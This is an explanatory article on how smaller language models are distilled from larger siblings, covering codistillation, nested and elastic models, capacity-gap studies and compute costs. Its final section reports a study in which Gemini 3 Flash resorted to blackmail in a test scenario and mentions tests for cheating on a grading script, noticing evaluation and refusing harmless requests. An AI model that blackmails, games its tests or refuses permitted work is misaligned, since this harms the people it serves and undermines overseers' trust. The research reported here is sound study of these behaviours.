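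The released models are weaker evidence that distillation works. Gemma 2's smallest model scored 52.2 on MMLU, while its predecessor of the same nominal size scored 42.3 despite training on more text. Google's team took the improvement as confirmation, but they had also changed the architecture between the two generations.

In post-training, the Gemma 2 students first trained on answers written mostly by a larger model, then on their own text with the teacher's guidance. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward model about ten times their size. The team filtered the written answers for unsafe content and for "mistaken self-identification", where a model gives the wrong name or maker for itself. A student that trains on another model's answers can easily copy such statements.

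The Qwen3 students, by contrast, began distillation only in post-training. They learned from the flagships' example answers, some with written reasoning and some without, and, as the developer intended, learned to switch between the two modes as the flagships do.

The scores below are for the reasoning mode. AIME is a mathematics competition, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, so it runs only some of its parameters, about 3 billion, for each token. The 235-billion-parameter flagship runs 22 billion.

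| Qwen3 model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235B (flagship) | 85.7 | 71.1 | 92.7 |
| 32B (flagship) | 81.4 | 68.4 | 90.9 |
| 30B | 80.4 | 65.8 | 89.5 |
| 14B | 79.3 | 64.0 | 88.6 |
| 8B | 76.0 | 62.0 | 87.5 |
| 4B | 73.8 | 55.9 | 83.7 |
| 1.7B | 48.3 | 40.1 | 73.9 |
| 0.6B | 10.7 | 27.9 | 55.6 |

Students with at least 4 billion parameters score fairly close to the flagships in mathematics, but smaller ones score much lower. The smallest solves about a tenth of the competition problems and does little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. All the students were trained with the same recipe, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the recipe and how much from the limits of a small base model.

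The Qwen team ran a more direct test on the 8-billion-parameter model. They started from a copy that had already been trained on text generated by the teachers, then continued with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and coding problems.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting copy | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | |
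| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing time, though the developer must already have a good teacher. The team also measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged at 90.0 percent for the 2024 competition and 83.3 percent for 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3 and 86.7 percent. The team concluded that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve. But each competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is one problem per year, which is much weaker evidence than the improvement in average scores.

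A large sibling can also influence the others when developers use it to filter their training problems. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes this for Qwen3-VL, the later family for images and text. The team tested an unfinished version of the largest sibling, the 235-billion-parameter model, on each candidate problem for reinforcement learning and dropped any image problem it got wrong in all 16 attempts.

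Google kept using distillation after Gemma 2. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) quotes the Gemma 3 report as crediting "a large IT teacher", where IT stands for instruction-tuned, and infers from a similar description that Gemma 4's post-training also includes some distillation. The article also describes a newer use, in which the teachers are usually no larger than the student. A developer makes several copies of one base model, trains each with reinforcement learning in a different field, such as mathematics or programming, and then distils these specialists into a single model. DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra both use this method, and Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten specialists. If such a model later teaches smaller siblings, a trait in a small model could have come from any of the specialists.

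### Codistillation

In direct distillation, the teacher is usually complete before the students start. Codistillation trains the teacher and the student at the same time. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, introduced the term for several copies of one model that all learn from each other. For a text $x$ with correct next token $y$, copy $i$ of $N$ has the loss

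$$\mathcal{L}_i=\phi\big(y,\,F_i(x)\big)+\psi\Big(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}F_j(x),\;F_i(x)\Big)$$

where $F_i(x)$ stands for the copy's predictions. The term with $\phi$ is the ordinary loss. The term with $\psi$ measures how far the copy is from the average of the others. If there are three copies and two of them give *tea* probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the target for the third is 0.5. The researchers switched this term on only after an initial period, because predictions from the start of training are of little use and may even do harm.

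When one training run is spread over more and more machines, each extra machine eventually adds almost no speed, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. To get around this, Anil and colleagues gave each group of machines its own copy of the model, and the groups exchanged copies only occasionally. This let them train on very large datasets about twice as fast. Predictions from copies that were 50 updates old worked about as well as fresh ones.

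Old predictions remain useful because a prediction, such as a probability of 0.6 for *tea*, means the same thing in every model. A given weight can play entirely different roles even in two models that behave alike. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) describes the goal as getting the models to compute the same function without needing the same parameters.

Anil and colleagues' definition of codistillation requires all the models to have the same architecture, which rules out siblings of different sizes. But the loss compares only predictions, so the method also works between models of different sizes that share a vocabulary. Meta used the term in this looser sense for Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a summary of what Meta has made public, describes Maverick as codistilled from the unfinished Behemoth. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters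 for each token, while Behemoth uses 288 billion of nearly 2 trillion.

Computing the probabilities takes a lot of processing with a teacher that large. But the teacher already computes them for every batch during its own training, so if the student trains on the same text, the developer can reuse them. The student then learns from many unfinished versions of the teacher, though, and could pick up early mistakes that the teacher later stops making. How far this happened with Maverick is unknown. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the details of the distillation as undisclosed.

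### Nested models

In a nested design, the small model is a part of the large one. *MatFormer* (2023) nests the feed-forward networks, which account for around 60 percent of a transformer's size and computation. The smallest model uses the first few units in each of these layers, the next size adds more, and the largest uses all of them. All sizes have the same number of layers and the same attention heads.

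This limits how small a MatFormer model can get. Godey and Artzi calculated that a 3-billion-parameter MatFormer could not contain a model smaller than about 1.05 billion parameters, even with every feed-forward unit removed. Every size would also need the same amount of memory per token to store the attention layers' record of earlier text.

In Godey and Artzi's design, each larger model contains all the layers of the smaller ones. The 500-million-parameter model has 24 layers with a hidden dimension of 1,024. The 1.5-billion model adds 10 wider layers, with a hidden dimension of 2,304, and the 3-billion model adds 5 more, with a hidden dimension of 4,352. Each size has its own output layer, which turns the final list of numbers into probabilities, so a developer can detach any of the models and use it alone. The nested family has 3.2 billion parameters in total, compared with 5.2 billion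 for three separate models.

The difficulty is the junction between two sizes, because the small model produces 1,024 numbers for each token and the next layer needs 2,304. Godey and Artzi fill the remaining 1,280 places with a new embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for each token. Since outputs tend to be much larger than embeddings, they first shrink the small model's output to the same length as the new embedding. If $o_m$ is the output of model $m$, $e_{m+1}$ is the new embedding and $T_{m+1}$ is the next block of layers, then

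$$\tilde{o}_m=o_m\cdot\frac{\|e_{m+1}\|}{\|o_m\|},\qquad o_{m+1}=T_{m+1}\big([\,\tilde{o}_m,\;e_{m+1}]\big)$$

Suppose the small model's output is (30, 40), which has length 50, and the new embedding is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3. Multiplying the output by 3/50 gives (1.8, 2.4), which also has length 3. The next block receives the two vectors joined together as (1.8, 2.4, 1, 2, 2), and neither the scaling nor the joining uses any weights of its own.

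Running the largest model automatically runs the smaller ones inside it, so the probabilities for every size are available at each step. The smaller models can therefore learn from the largest at almost no extra cost. The loss for a smaller model $m$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^m=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}^m_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}^m_{\text{teacher}}$$

where the term for text is the ordinary next-token loss and the term for the teacher is the soft-label loss against the largest model. Godey and Artzi set $\alpha$ to 0.3. In the kettle example, suppose the large model gives the teacher's probabilities, the small model is the broad student, and the next word in the text is *tea*. The loss on the text is −log 0.40 = 0.916 and the soft-label loss is 1.031, so the combined loss is 0.7 · 0.916 + 0.3 · 1.031 = 0.951.

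The largest model has only the ordinary loss, and training minimises the sum over all sizes. The distillation term treats the large model's probabilities as fixed, so it does not directly pull them towards the small model's. But models in a nested family share weights, so any adjustment made for the small model also changes the large one.

Godey and Artzi trained the nested family on 35 billion tokens of educational web text and compared it with three models trained separately on the same data. They also compared it with the separate models stopped at 23 billion tokens, where their total compute matched that of the nested run. The scores are averages over seven multiple-choice tests.

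| Size | Separate, same tokens | Separate, same computing | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 47.0 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| 1.5B | 52.4 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| 3B | 53.5 | 52.0 | 53.3 |

The nested family came within half a point of the separate models at every size and used 36 percent less computing, based on GPU hours. On text from other sources, such as scientific papers and novels, the two larger nested models predicted slightly better on average than the separate ones.

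The comparison has two limitations. First, the two smaller nested models had a teacher and the separate models did not, so the results show that nesting and distillation together can match independent training, but not whether nesting would match direct distillation. Second, the runs were very short, at about 11 tokens per parameter for the largest model.

Smaller tests, using three models of 50, 100 and 200 million parameters, show what each part of the design contributes. The numbers are perplexities, so lower is better.

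| Version | 50M | 100M | 200M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 26.07 | 18.87 | 15.21 |
| Full nested design | 26.16 | 18.43 | 15.62 |
| Without distillation | 26.62 | 18.57 | 15.46 |
| Without shrinking the output | 26.69 | 18.44 | 15.67 |
| With zeros instead of a new embedding | 26.98 | 18.83 | 16.01 |

Nesting improved the middle model in every version and made the largest worse. Distillation helped the two smaller models but made the largest slightly worse, because the models share weights. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.7 harmed all three sizes. Godey and Artzi could change how performance was distributed across sizes by counting some more heavily in the total loss, and the best setting removed about 15 percent of the remaining gap to the separate models.

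Nested siblings also make more similar predictions. The 1.5-billion and 3-billion models agreed on the most likely next token 5.7 percent more often than two separately trained models of those sizes, the largest difference of any pair. In the smaller tests, the siblings' probabilities moved closer together as $\alpha$ rose, so distillation accounts for at least part of this similarity.

The agreement is useful in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all at once. The large model accepts more of the draft when the two agree more often. Nested models also save memory because the large model can reuse what the small one has already computed. The nested pair produced about 2,650 tokens per second with six-token drafts, compared with about 2,100 for the separate pair.

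Godey and Artzi studied only pretraining and left post-training an open question. A developer could detach the models and post-train each separately, but then they would no longer share weights. Post-training them together would keep the savings, but a behavior that one model learned could spread to the others through the shared layers.

### Elastic models from a finished parent

NVIDIA's elastic models apply nesting to a model that is already trained. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi and colleagues used 110 billion tokens to turn a 12-billion-parameter model into a nested family that also contains models of 9 and 6 billion parameters. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) did the same with a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, using 160 billion tokens to nest models of 23 and 12 billion parameters inside it.

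The team first sorts the parent's parts by importance, so that each smaller model consists of the highest-ranked parts of the next larger one. The router, a small extra network, learns how many parts of each kind to keep at each size. Each training sample goes to one size, which learns to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of the original parent. The sizes are therefore trained together, but only after the parent. As in NVIDIA's pruned chain, habits from the parent's post-training can reach the smaller models.

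Because the models share weights, training that improves one size can also make another worse. When the team divided long training texts equally among the three, the smaller models improved and the largest got worse, so the team gave half of the long texts to the 30-billion-parameter model, 30 percent to the 23-billion one and 20 percent to the smallest. In the results below, the last three tests measure how well a model handles customer requests as an agent.

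| Test | Parent | Nested 30B | Nested 23B | Nested 12B | Kept at 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.9 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 68.3 | 87% |
| GPQA | 73.1 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 78% |
| Airline service | 44.7 | 43.3 | 38.7 | 24.7 | 55% |
| Retail service | 53.5 | 59.4 | 55.6 | 49.1 | 92% |
| Telecom service | 31.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 29.3 | 95% |

The largest nested model is about as good as its parent. The smaller models keep more of the parent's mathematical ability than of its scientific knowledge, as in the Ministral family. On the agent tests, the smallest model lost almost half of the parent's score on airline requests but less than a tenth on retail and telecom requests. The team writes that the nested models match or beat independently trained models of comparable size. This claim is untested for the two smaller siblings, because NVIDIA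 never trained separate models of 12 or 23 billion parameters, and the only outside comparison in the main results is a Qwen3 model of 30 billion.

Both NVIDIA papers report that the method reduces training 360-fold compared with training from scratch. For *Nemotron Elastic*, this figure compares 110 billion tokens with roughly 40 trillion and excludes the tokens used to train the parent model. The same paper's introduction gives a factor of 40 for what appears to be the same comparison. Godey and Artzi point out that elastic methods assume a trained large model already exists, while their own design trains the whole family from the start.

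A nested family needs only as much memory as its largest member. For *Star Elastic*, that is 58.9 gigabytes, compared with an estimated 126.1 for three separate models. A system can also switch between siblings in the middle of an answer. In NVIDIA's tests, the best balance of speed and accuracy usually came from having the 23-billion-parameter model write the reasoning and the 30-billion-parameter model write the final answer.

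### What developers disclose

Reports on families with downloadable weights vary in how clearly they identify the teacher. The table covers the smaller models in each family.

| Family | Teacher | What the smaller models received |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 2 | A larger model, not named; a remark in the report points to the 27B for the 9B | Probabilities in pretraining; text and probabilities in post-training |
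| Google, Gemma 3 | A large instruction-tuned model | Distillation in post-training |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Not stated outright | Some distillation, as Hugging Face infers |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | The 235B or 32B flagship; the report does not specify which one taught which student | Text, then probabilities on the student's own text |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Behemoth, while still in training | Codistillation; details undisclosed |
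| Mistral, Ministral 3 | Mistral Small 3.1 in pretraining; a version of Mistral Medium 3 in post-training, according to *Ministral 3* | Pruned weights and probabilities |
| NVIDIA, Star Elastic | A frozen copy of the 30B parent | Shared weights and probabilities |

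## Which order gives better small models for the compute?

If a developer already has a good large model, distilling it directly into several smaller ones usually gives better results for the compute than training each one separately, as long as the smaller models' training is fairly short. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is much less certain whether distilling through models of intermediate size helps. That idea comes from image recognition experiments in 2019, and tests on language models are still few and small.

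### The capacity gap and intermediate teachers

In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019), Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small 2-layer image network to imitate teachers with 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose with the teacher's depth and then fell, an effect called the capacity gap.

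The researchers attributed this to three effects. A stronger teacher gives more accurate targets, which helps the student. But its behaviour becomes too complex for a small student to copy. It also assigns more probability to its top answer, so its soft labels contain less information about the alternatives.

Their remedy was a teacher assistant, a network of intermediate size that learns from the large network and then teaches the student. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent. ResNet is a common design for image networks, and ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

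| Student and images | No teacher | Direct distillation | One assistant | Gain from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 70.16 | 72.57 | 73.51 | 0.94 |
| Plain network, CIFAR-100 | 41.09 | 44.57 | 44.92 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.52 | 88.65 | 88.98 | 0.33 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.37 | 61.41 | 61.82 | 0.41 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 65.20 | 66.60 | 67.36 | 0.76 |

Using an assistant raised the student's accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points over direct distillation. Each accuracy is the best test result from 120 trials with different settings, so the search could account for some of these small differences. For the plain networks, the best assistant had 4 layers, which is closer to the student's 2 than to the teacher's 10, but its accuracy was roughly halfway between theirs. The team also tried every path through the intermediate sizes, and the longest, from 10 to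 8 to 6 to 4 to 2 layers, gave the best 2-layer student.

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, confirmed the capacity gap but found no benefit from a chain. They used small, medium and large versions of one network on CIFAR-10 and ran each experiment five times. The small network's average error was 8.76 percent without a teacher and 8.03 percent with the large network as its teacher. Distilling from large to medium to small gave 7.99 percent, a difference from direct distillation that is within the variation between runs. Of these options, the small network did best, with an error of 7.68 percent, when its teacher was a medium network trained without a teacher.

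If large teachers failed because they were too certain, a higher temperature should help, since it spreads the teacher's probabilities more evenly. But when Cho and Hariharan raised the temperature to 20 on ImageNet, larger teachers still produced worse students. On CIFAR-10, the small network disagreed with the large teacher on 7.0 percent of test images and with the medium one on 6.3 percent. This suggests that the student could not copy the large teacher, and that an intermediate step did not solve the problem. Stopping the large teacher's training early worked better, and made it at least as useful as the best fully trained medium one.

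A year later, Son, Na and colleagues argued in *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) that long chains accumulate errors. If an assistant learns something wrong, it passes the mistake on to the next one, which adds mistakes of its own. They repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with chains of different lengths and compared them with a dense version, in which each network learns from all the larger ones at once.

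| Assistants | Chain | Dense version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.56 | |
| 1 | 44.57 | 45.85 |
| 3 | 45.14 | 48.92 |
| 7 | 44.07 | 49.56 |

The ordinary chain improved up to three assistants and then got worse, while the dense version kept improving. Having several teachers does not by itself explain the gain, because four separately trained teachers of different sizes gave only 43.25. Son and colleagues found that neighbouring networks shared more errors in the ordinary chain than in the dense version. That fits their explanation, but the networks in the dense version were more accurate, which could also reduce the overlap.

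Son and colleagues report a score of 42.56 for direct distillation into a 2-layer student, while Mirzadeh and colleagues report 44.57 for the same student. Using one 6-layer assistant gives a two-point gain over the lower score but no gain over the higher one.

These experiments used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about language models. Later work has supported the existence of the capacity gap more than it has supported the chain as a remedy. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cites reports of the gap when language models learn from a teacher's written reasoning, but questions whether the usual tests show how much the gap matters in practice.

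Researchers have also looked for remedies that don't need a chain of ever smaller models. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the teacher to the student, partly by penalising long-winded reasoning. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews progressive distillation, in which a single student learns from a series of increasingly strong teachers. These teachers can be saved copies from different points in one model's training.

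### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple ran the largest controlled study of these questions for language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, with no ordinary next-token loss.

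The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss on ordinary text. In the formula, $L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ is its number of training tokens. The term $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments.

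$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

The first term is the teacher's own loss, and everything after the plus sign is the student's shortfall in imitating the teacher. The shortfall shrinks when the student is larger or trains for longer, and it grows when the teacher gets better. Suppose a teacher has a loss of 2.5 and the student falls short by 0.20, so the student's loss is 2.70. With a better teacher, at 2.3, the shortfall might be 0.35 and the student's loss 2.65. With a still better teacher, at 2.2, the shortfall might be 0.50, which puts the student's loss back at 2.70. The formula's predictions were within about 1 percent of the measured losses.

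The teacher's size and training data do not appear in the formula because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. So a small teacher trained for a very long time can be too strong for a student, while a large one trained briefly can suit it well. This could explain why Cho and Hariharan got better students by stopping the teacher early.

Busbridge and colleagues also give a mathematical example of how a better teacher can produce a worse student. In a version with small numbers, the models try to learn the vector (3, 4, 12), but no model's vector can be longer than 5. A weak teacher that can represent only the first two numbers learns (3, 4, 0), which is a distance of 12 from the target. A strong teacher that can represent all three does best by shrinking them in proportion, to about (1.15, 1.54, 4.62), which is only 8 away. A student that can represent only the first two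 numbers learns (3, 4, 0) from the weak teacher but (1.15, 1.54, 0) from the strong one, so its distance from the target rises from 12 to about 12.4. The strong teacher is less accurate on the first two numbers, and its larger gain is on the third, which the student cannot represent.

Busbridge and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the ideal teacher's size grows roughly in proportion to the student's. They show that this holds when the teachers were trained with an efficient balance of model size and training data. A single teacher is therefore unlikely to be ideal for every smaller model in a family.

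Whether to distil depends mostly on whether the developer has to count the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training for the same compute, up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up, because a student with enough data can reach the limit of its capacity without a teacher. If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training is better at every budget except very large ones, where the two are about equal. Distillation can still be the better choice if the teacher is used to train several students or is a useful product itself, as the largest model in a family normally is.

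The best kind of teacher also depends on where the developer spends compute. If the developer only has to run the teacher, the best choice is a fairly small model trained on a very large amount of text, since it takes little compute to run for its quality. If the developer has to train the teacher but can store its outputs for many students, the compute needed to run it hardly matters. The best teacher is then the one that reaches its loss with the least training compute, which is a larger model trained on less text.

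The study has limits that matter for real model families. It covered only soft labels, and it measured loss on web text, which predicts scores on standard English tests well but is a weak guide to reasoning ability. The Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 70 times the most that Apple's team used, so any claim that distillation has an advantage at that scale is an extrapolation. More recent work supports the main warning about strong teachers. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites a study by Lu and Liu from the same year, which found that making the teacher larger or training it for longer could stop helping the student in pretraining, or even harm it.

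### Mistral's tests of different teachers

Mistral found something similar while building Ministral 3, the family whose weights pass down a chain of pruned models. *Ministral 3* reports that the team pretrained the 14-billion-parameter model once with its 24-billion-parameter parent, Mistral Small 3.1, as the teacher and once with the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3. The parent produced the better student on every benchmark shown. The team did not equalise the compute of the two runs, and that should have favoured the larger teacher.

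The capacity gap is one explanation, and the team cites Apple's study in support. But the 14-billion-parameter student was made from the 24-billion-parameter model, so its predictions probably resembled that teacher's from the start. Apple's formula does not cover students that inherit their teacher's weights. To tell whether the capacity gap or this inheritance explains the result, Mistral would have to repeat the comparison with a student that starts from random weights.

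In post-training the stronger teacher was better, though the paper gives no figures for this. One possible reason is that the student has less to learn in post-training. In pretraining it has to match the teacher on every kind of text, but in post-training it mainly has to learn how to answer requests, and a small model may have enough capacity for that.

The team also compared two versions of Mistral Medium 3 as teachers for SFT, one post-trained with SFT alone and the other also trained on human preferences between answers. The second was always substantially better, and its students kept their advantage even after their own preference training. In pretraining too, a post-trained teacher was better than a base model. It improved the student's mathematics, as mentioned earlier, and also strongly improved its programming and slightly improved its answers to questions with images. The team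 notes that this agrees with *Distilled Pretraining* by Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025). These results give developers a reason to finish a teacher's post-training before using it to train smaller models.

### Chain-based Distillation

*Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent argument for chains. Its main chain starts with GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and continues with GPT-2 models of 762, 345 and 117 million. Each smaller model learns from the one before it for 5,000 steps, using reverse KL.

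The method then produces sizes in between without further distillation. The researchers take the nearest smaller and larger models in the chain, adjust both to the desired shape by copying or removing layers and dimensions, and average their weights:

$$\Theta_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\Theta_{\text{small}}+(1-\alpha)\,\Theta_{\text{large}}$$

If a weight is 0.2 in the smaller model and 0.6 in the larger one, and α is 0.9, that weight starts at 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.24 in the new model. An α of 0.9 worked best for a 138-million-parameter model, which is close in size to the smallest in the chain.

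In the headline result, this 138-million-parameter model, with no pretraining of its own, beats a model of the same size trained from random weights on 10 billion tokens. Both models were fine-tuned on each task before testing. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the model from the GPT-2 chain scored 30.59 and the one trained from scratch scored 29.27. But the scratch model had scored 31.81 after only 1 billion tokens, and its decline with more data suggests a noisy or poorly tuned baseline. The scratch model also scored higher on summarising news articles, by 35.26 to 32.19.

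The comparison also leaves out most of the compute behind the chain, because all its models were public ones that their developers had already pretrained. Beating a randomly initialised model mainly shows that pretrained weights are useful, which is not in dispute.

The paper compares a chain with direct distillation on Dolly, a collection of instructions with written answers. The score measures how much a model's wording overlaps with the reference answer. GPT-2 XL scored 27.94. The 117-million-parameter model scored 23.30 when it learned directly from GPT-2 XL and 26.02 at the end of the chain, so the chain recovered more than half of the points lost in direct distillation.

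This is a larger gain than in most of the image experiments, but the chain needed three rounds of distillation to produce the model. Shi and colleagues report no repeated runs and no comparison of the chain with direct distillation at equal compute. Their test labelled as a check on compute fairness instead compares averaging two models' weights with expanding a single model. The training data for the distillation also came from Dolly, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

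Shi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a chain is better. They give an upper bound on the final student's error, which adds up the errors from each step. Part of each step's error is the approximation error, written ε, which measures how closely a model of the student's kind can imitate its teacher. For a teacher $G$, one intermediate model $H$ and a student $S$, the argument needs

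$$\varepsilon_{H\leftarrow G}+\varepsilon_{S\leftarrow H}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{S\leftarrow G}$$

The paper assumes this inequality, which is most of what its argument needs to prove. Suppose the direct error is 0.30. If the two smaller steps have errors of 0.12 and 0.15, their sum is 0.27 and the chain has the better bound. If the errors are 0.18 and 0.20, their sum is 0.38 and the direct route has the better bound. We would have to measure the errors to know which case applies. There is also reason to doubt the assumption, because if approximation errors behave like distances, a route through an intermediate point can never be shorter than the direct one, and the chain could at best tie.

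Even when the assumption holds, a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error. Mirzadeh and colleagues used an argument of the same form in 2019 and acknowledged that it concerned bounds rather than actual performance. A chain could still help in ways the bound leaves out, such as by making training more stable, but that also needs to be tested experimentally.

### What each order costs

A common approximation is that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to compute the predictions and 4 to work out how to change the weights. Running a finished teacher takes only the first 2. An 8-billion-parameter student that trains on a trillion tokens therefore needs

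$$6\times 8\times10^{9}\times10^{12}=4.8\times10^{22}$$

operations. Running a 24-billion-parameter teacher on the same text adds 2 × 24 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²², which doubles the cost. A 14-billion teacher adds only 2.8 × 10²². For a single student, then, using an intermediate model as the teacher saves about a fifth of the total, provided the intermediate model already exists.

The result changes when the developer wants a whole family of models. Suppose a 24-billion-parameter model exists and the developer wants smaller models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, each trained on the same trillion tokens. The compute figures below are in units of 10²² operations.

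| Plan | Training the students | Running the teachers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| Direct distillation, teacher run again for each student | 15.0 | 14.4 | 29.4 |
| Direct distillation, teacher run once and outputs shared | 15.0 | 4.8 | 19.8 |
| Chain, each model teaching the next | 15.0 | 9.2 | 24.2 |

The chain takes less compute than running the large teacher three times, because its later teachers are smaller. But direct distillation takes even less if the developer runs the teacher once and stores its probabilities for all three students. A chain can't reuse probabilities this way, since every student has a different teacher. If the developer also had to train the 24-billion-parameter model for this purpose, each trillion tokens of its training would add 14.4 to the compute for both kinds of distillation.

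Storage limits this saving. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, like Ministral's, and two bytes per probability, the full outputs for a trillion tokens would take up about 262 petabytes. Keeping only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, at six bytes each, would reduce that to a manageable 120 terabytes, but the student would then learn nothing about the teacher's probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary.

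Sharing also requires every student to train on the same text. This isn't possible in on-policy distillation, because each student generates its own text and the teacher has to process all of it. It also isn't possible with Mistral's recipe, because each size trained on a different part of the data. Mistral's savings came from the pruned starting weights, so starting each model from the previous one's weights can save compute even when using the previous model as the teacher does not.

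The table assumes equal amounts of text, but a fair test would give every plan equal compute. With the 19.8 units of compute that shared direct distillation needs, a developer could instead train the three models independently on 1.32 trillion tokens each. No published experiment appears to compare a chain, direct distillation and independent training with equal compute at the scale of current model families. NVIDIA's comparison of one-step and two-step pruning is closer to that scale than Shi and colleagues' test, but it did not equalise compute either.

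Chains also take more calendar time. Suppose a group of machines performs 4 × 10²¹ operations a day. In the chain above, the 14-billion model takes 33 days, the 8-billion one 19 and the 3-billion one 8.5, for a total of about 60 days. With direct distillation, the teacher takes 12 days to process the text. Three groups of machines can then train the students at the same time, and the slowest takes 21 days, for a total of 33 days. Independent runs, also in parallel, would take 21 days. A developer with only one group of machines would save less time over the chain, since direct distillation would take about 50 days and independent runs about 38.

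A developer can shorten a chain by overlapping some of the work. Mistral pruned its 14-billion-parameter model to start the 8-billion one while the larger model was still in long-context training. But each run still depends on the one before it, so if the team finds a serious fault in the 14-billion model after the smaller ones have trained, it may have to repeat all three runs. With direct distillation, it could retrain that one model and keep the others.

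## Do smaller models take on a larger sibling's unwanted behaviour?

They can, at least when the smaller model trains on text the larger one wrote. In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from its larger sibling, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash then doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, as it does after Google's normal training. Both faults largely disappeared when Flash was trained instead on answers to the same prompts from other companies' models.

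The pairing resembles what Google does. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gives the Flash models as an example of routine distillation from larger Gemini models. The experiment was much simpler than a commercial training run, but it kept the prompts fixed and changed only the teacher, so it shows more directly where a trait comes from.

### Which stage of training shapes Gemini's behaviour

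Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* first looked for the stage of training that gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. The researchers put the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash through SFT alone and compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

In some tests the models faced dilemmas, and a grading model judged whether they made the wrong decision and whether they noticed they were being tested. Other tests counted how often the models answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones that looked dangerous. A programming test asked them to speed up an algorithm and timed the result with a script the models could not edit, so the grader could look for cheating. The researchers also ran 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and searched the models'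 reasoning and answers for unwanted behaviour, although many hits were probably false alarms.

The SFT-only models scored much like the released ones across these tests, which surprised the team. Google DeepMind does not extend the claim to other model families and adds that it may not hold for future Gemini models.

Readers of the post raised two good objections. The first is that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case the result shows little about the method in general. The second is that the comparison cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because every model in it had gone through both.

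Even if reinforcement learning changes a small model's behaviour very little, it can still matter indirectly, because it may have shaped the teacher that wrote the SFT answers. The team sees this as a benefit, because once a developer has trained a good behaviour into a teacher, it is easier to pass on to later models. A teacher could also pass on a bad behaviour this way.

### One set of prompts, four sets of answers

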